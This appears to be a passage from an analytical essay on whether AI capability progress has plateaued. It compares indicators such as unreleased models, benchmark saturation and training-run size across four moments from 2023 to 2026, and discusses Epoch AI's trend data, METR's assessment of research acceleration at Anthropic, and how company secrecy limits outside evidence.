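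| Unreleased model | Unclear: Google had announced Gemini Ultra | Helped: o1-preview implied a full o1 | Helped: OpenAI's Olympiad result | Helped: Astra's proofs |
| Stated reason | Helped: Altman's testimony | No help: "there is no wall" | Not needed: GPT-5 was out | Helped: a named threshold |
| Unsaturated tests | Misled: flat for about nine months | Helped: reasoning models had raised mathematics scores sharply | Helped: task lengths were still growing | No alarm: the shortfall was within the error |
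| Larger training run | Helped: OpenAI had not planned one | Misled: Orion | Misled: GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 | No evidence yet |
| Price of a given score | Weak help: Mixtral, a free model, matched GPT-3.5 | Weak help: GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4 | Weak help: GPT-5 mini beat March's record | Weak help: Google's cheaper Flash model beat its February flagship |

Late 2023 was the hardest of the four. GPT-4 had led for nine months, so a rule of two flat quarters would have signalled a plateau. That December, Google announced Gemini Ultra with a score of 90.0% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's published 86.4%. But Google had used a different prompting method, and Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the usual one. The best reason not to call a plateau was that OpenAI had apparently not yet tried to train a successor.

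By November 2024 an observer had enough information to reject an overall plateau. The Orion report was about larger pre-trained models, while o1-preview, released in September, used the newer method. The name "preview" also suggested that a better version was coming, and the full o1 followed in December. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later dated the acceleration to April 2024, about seven months before the headlines about a wall.

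In August 2025 most tests correctly indicated that capabilities had not plateaued, despite widespread talk that progress had hit a wall. The misleading evidence came from large training runs, as it had in 2024.

In August 2026, an observer needed Astra's proofs and OpenAI's explanation, in addition to the public scores, to see that a delay was much more likely than a plateau.

This record makes the tests look better than a fair trial would, because the tests were chosen after the answers were known. A bigger weakness is that none of the four moments was a real plateau, so the record can show how often a test raises a false alarm but not whether it would detect a plateau.

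### What a real plateau would look like

The case for a plateau would be most convincing if several companies finished training runs much larger than their previous ones, using their best methods, and their models scored within a few points of one another and of older models on tests that were still hard. This would have to last for at least two quarters, and longer if the last record had been far above the trend. Smaller companies would catch up and then stop at about the same level. Companies would also have little unreleased progress to show, and some would probably cut their orders for chips.

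Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, well above Epoch AI's trend line. The line does not reach 174 until mid-April 2027, and the lower edge of the 90% band does not reach it until around August. A winter in which no model beat that score would therefore be consistent with the old trend. Anyone who thinks progress has sped up since the summer would have reason to suspect a plateau sooner.

Usefulness could also level off while test scores kept rising. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This single comparison can't show whether the models were improving at the work.

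*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models can complete in OpenAI's and Google's own work with the length extrapolated from the ECI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

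If Naam is right, people who rely on benchmarks are overestimating how much work AI can do, and by a growing factor. But OpenAI's figure was still growing, so he is arguing for a slower pace, not a plateau. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report published the day before Naam's article. They also found that these abilities were getting harder to measure, which makes this kind of disagreement difficult to settle.

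### How secrecy weakens the tests

Companies choose what to publish and prefer to publish successes, so evidence of a stronger unreleased model should change a forecast much more than the lack of such evidence. Suppose a company with such a model demonstrates it 30% of the time, and a company without one never does. If the company shows nothing, the odds that it has no such model rise by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which would raise a 10% probability to 14%. A convincing demonstration would bring that probability close to zero.

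Rivals may keep their best models private as well. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported on 8 September that an unreleased research version of Claude had greatly improved on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis. Before that, an observer comparing public models could have thought Anthropic had nothing better than Fable 5.

Evidence of failed training runs is the hardest to get. The public learned of Orion's weak results because people inside OpenAI talked to reporters, and other companies may have had similar failures that never leaked. Companies publish their prices but mostly not the costs behind them, so a price cut may reflect a better model or a company's willingness to lose money.

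Even outsiders whom a company lets in may be unable to share what they find. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

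METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is close to the evidence an observer would most like to have, because METR looked inside a leading company for signs of a slowdown. But according to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.
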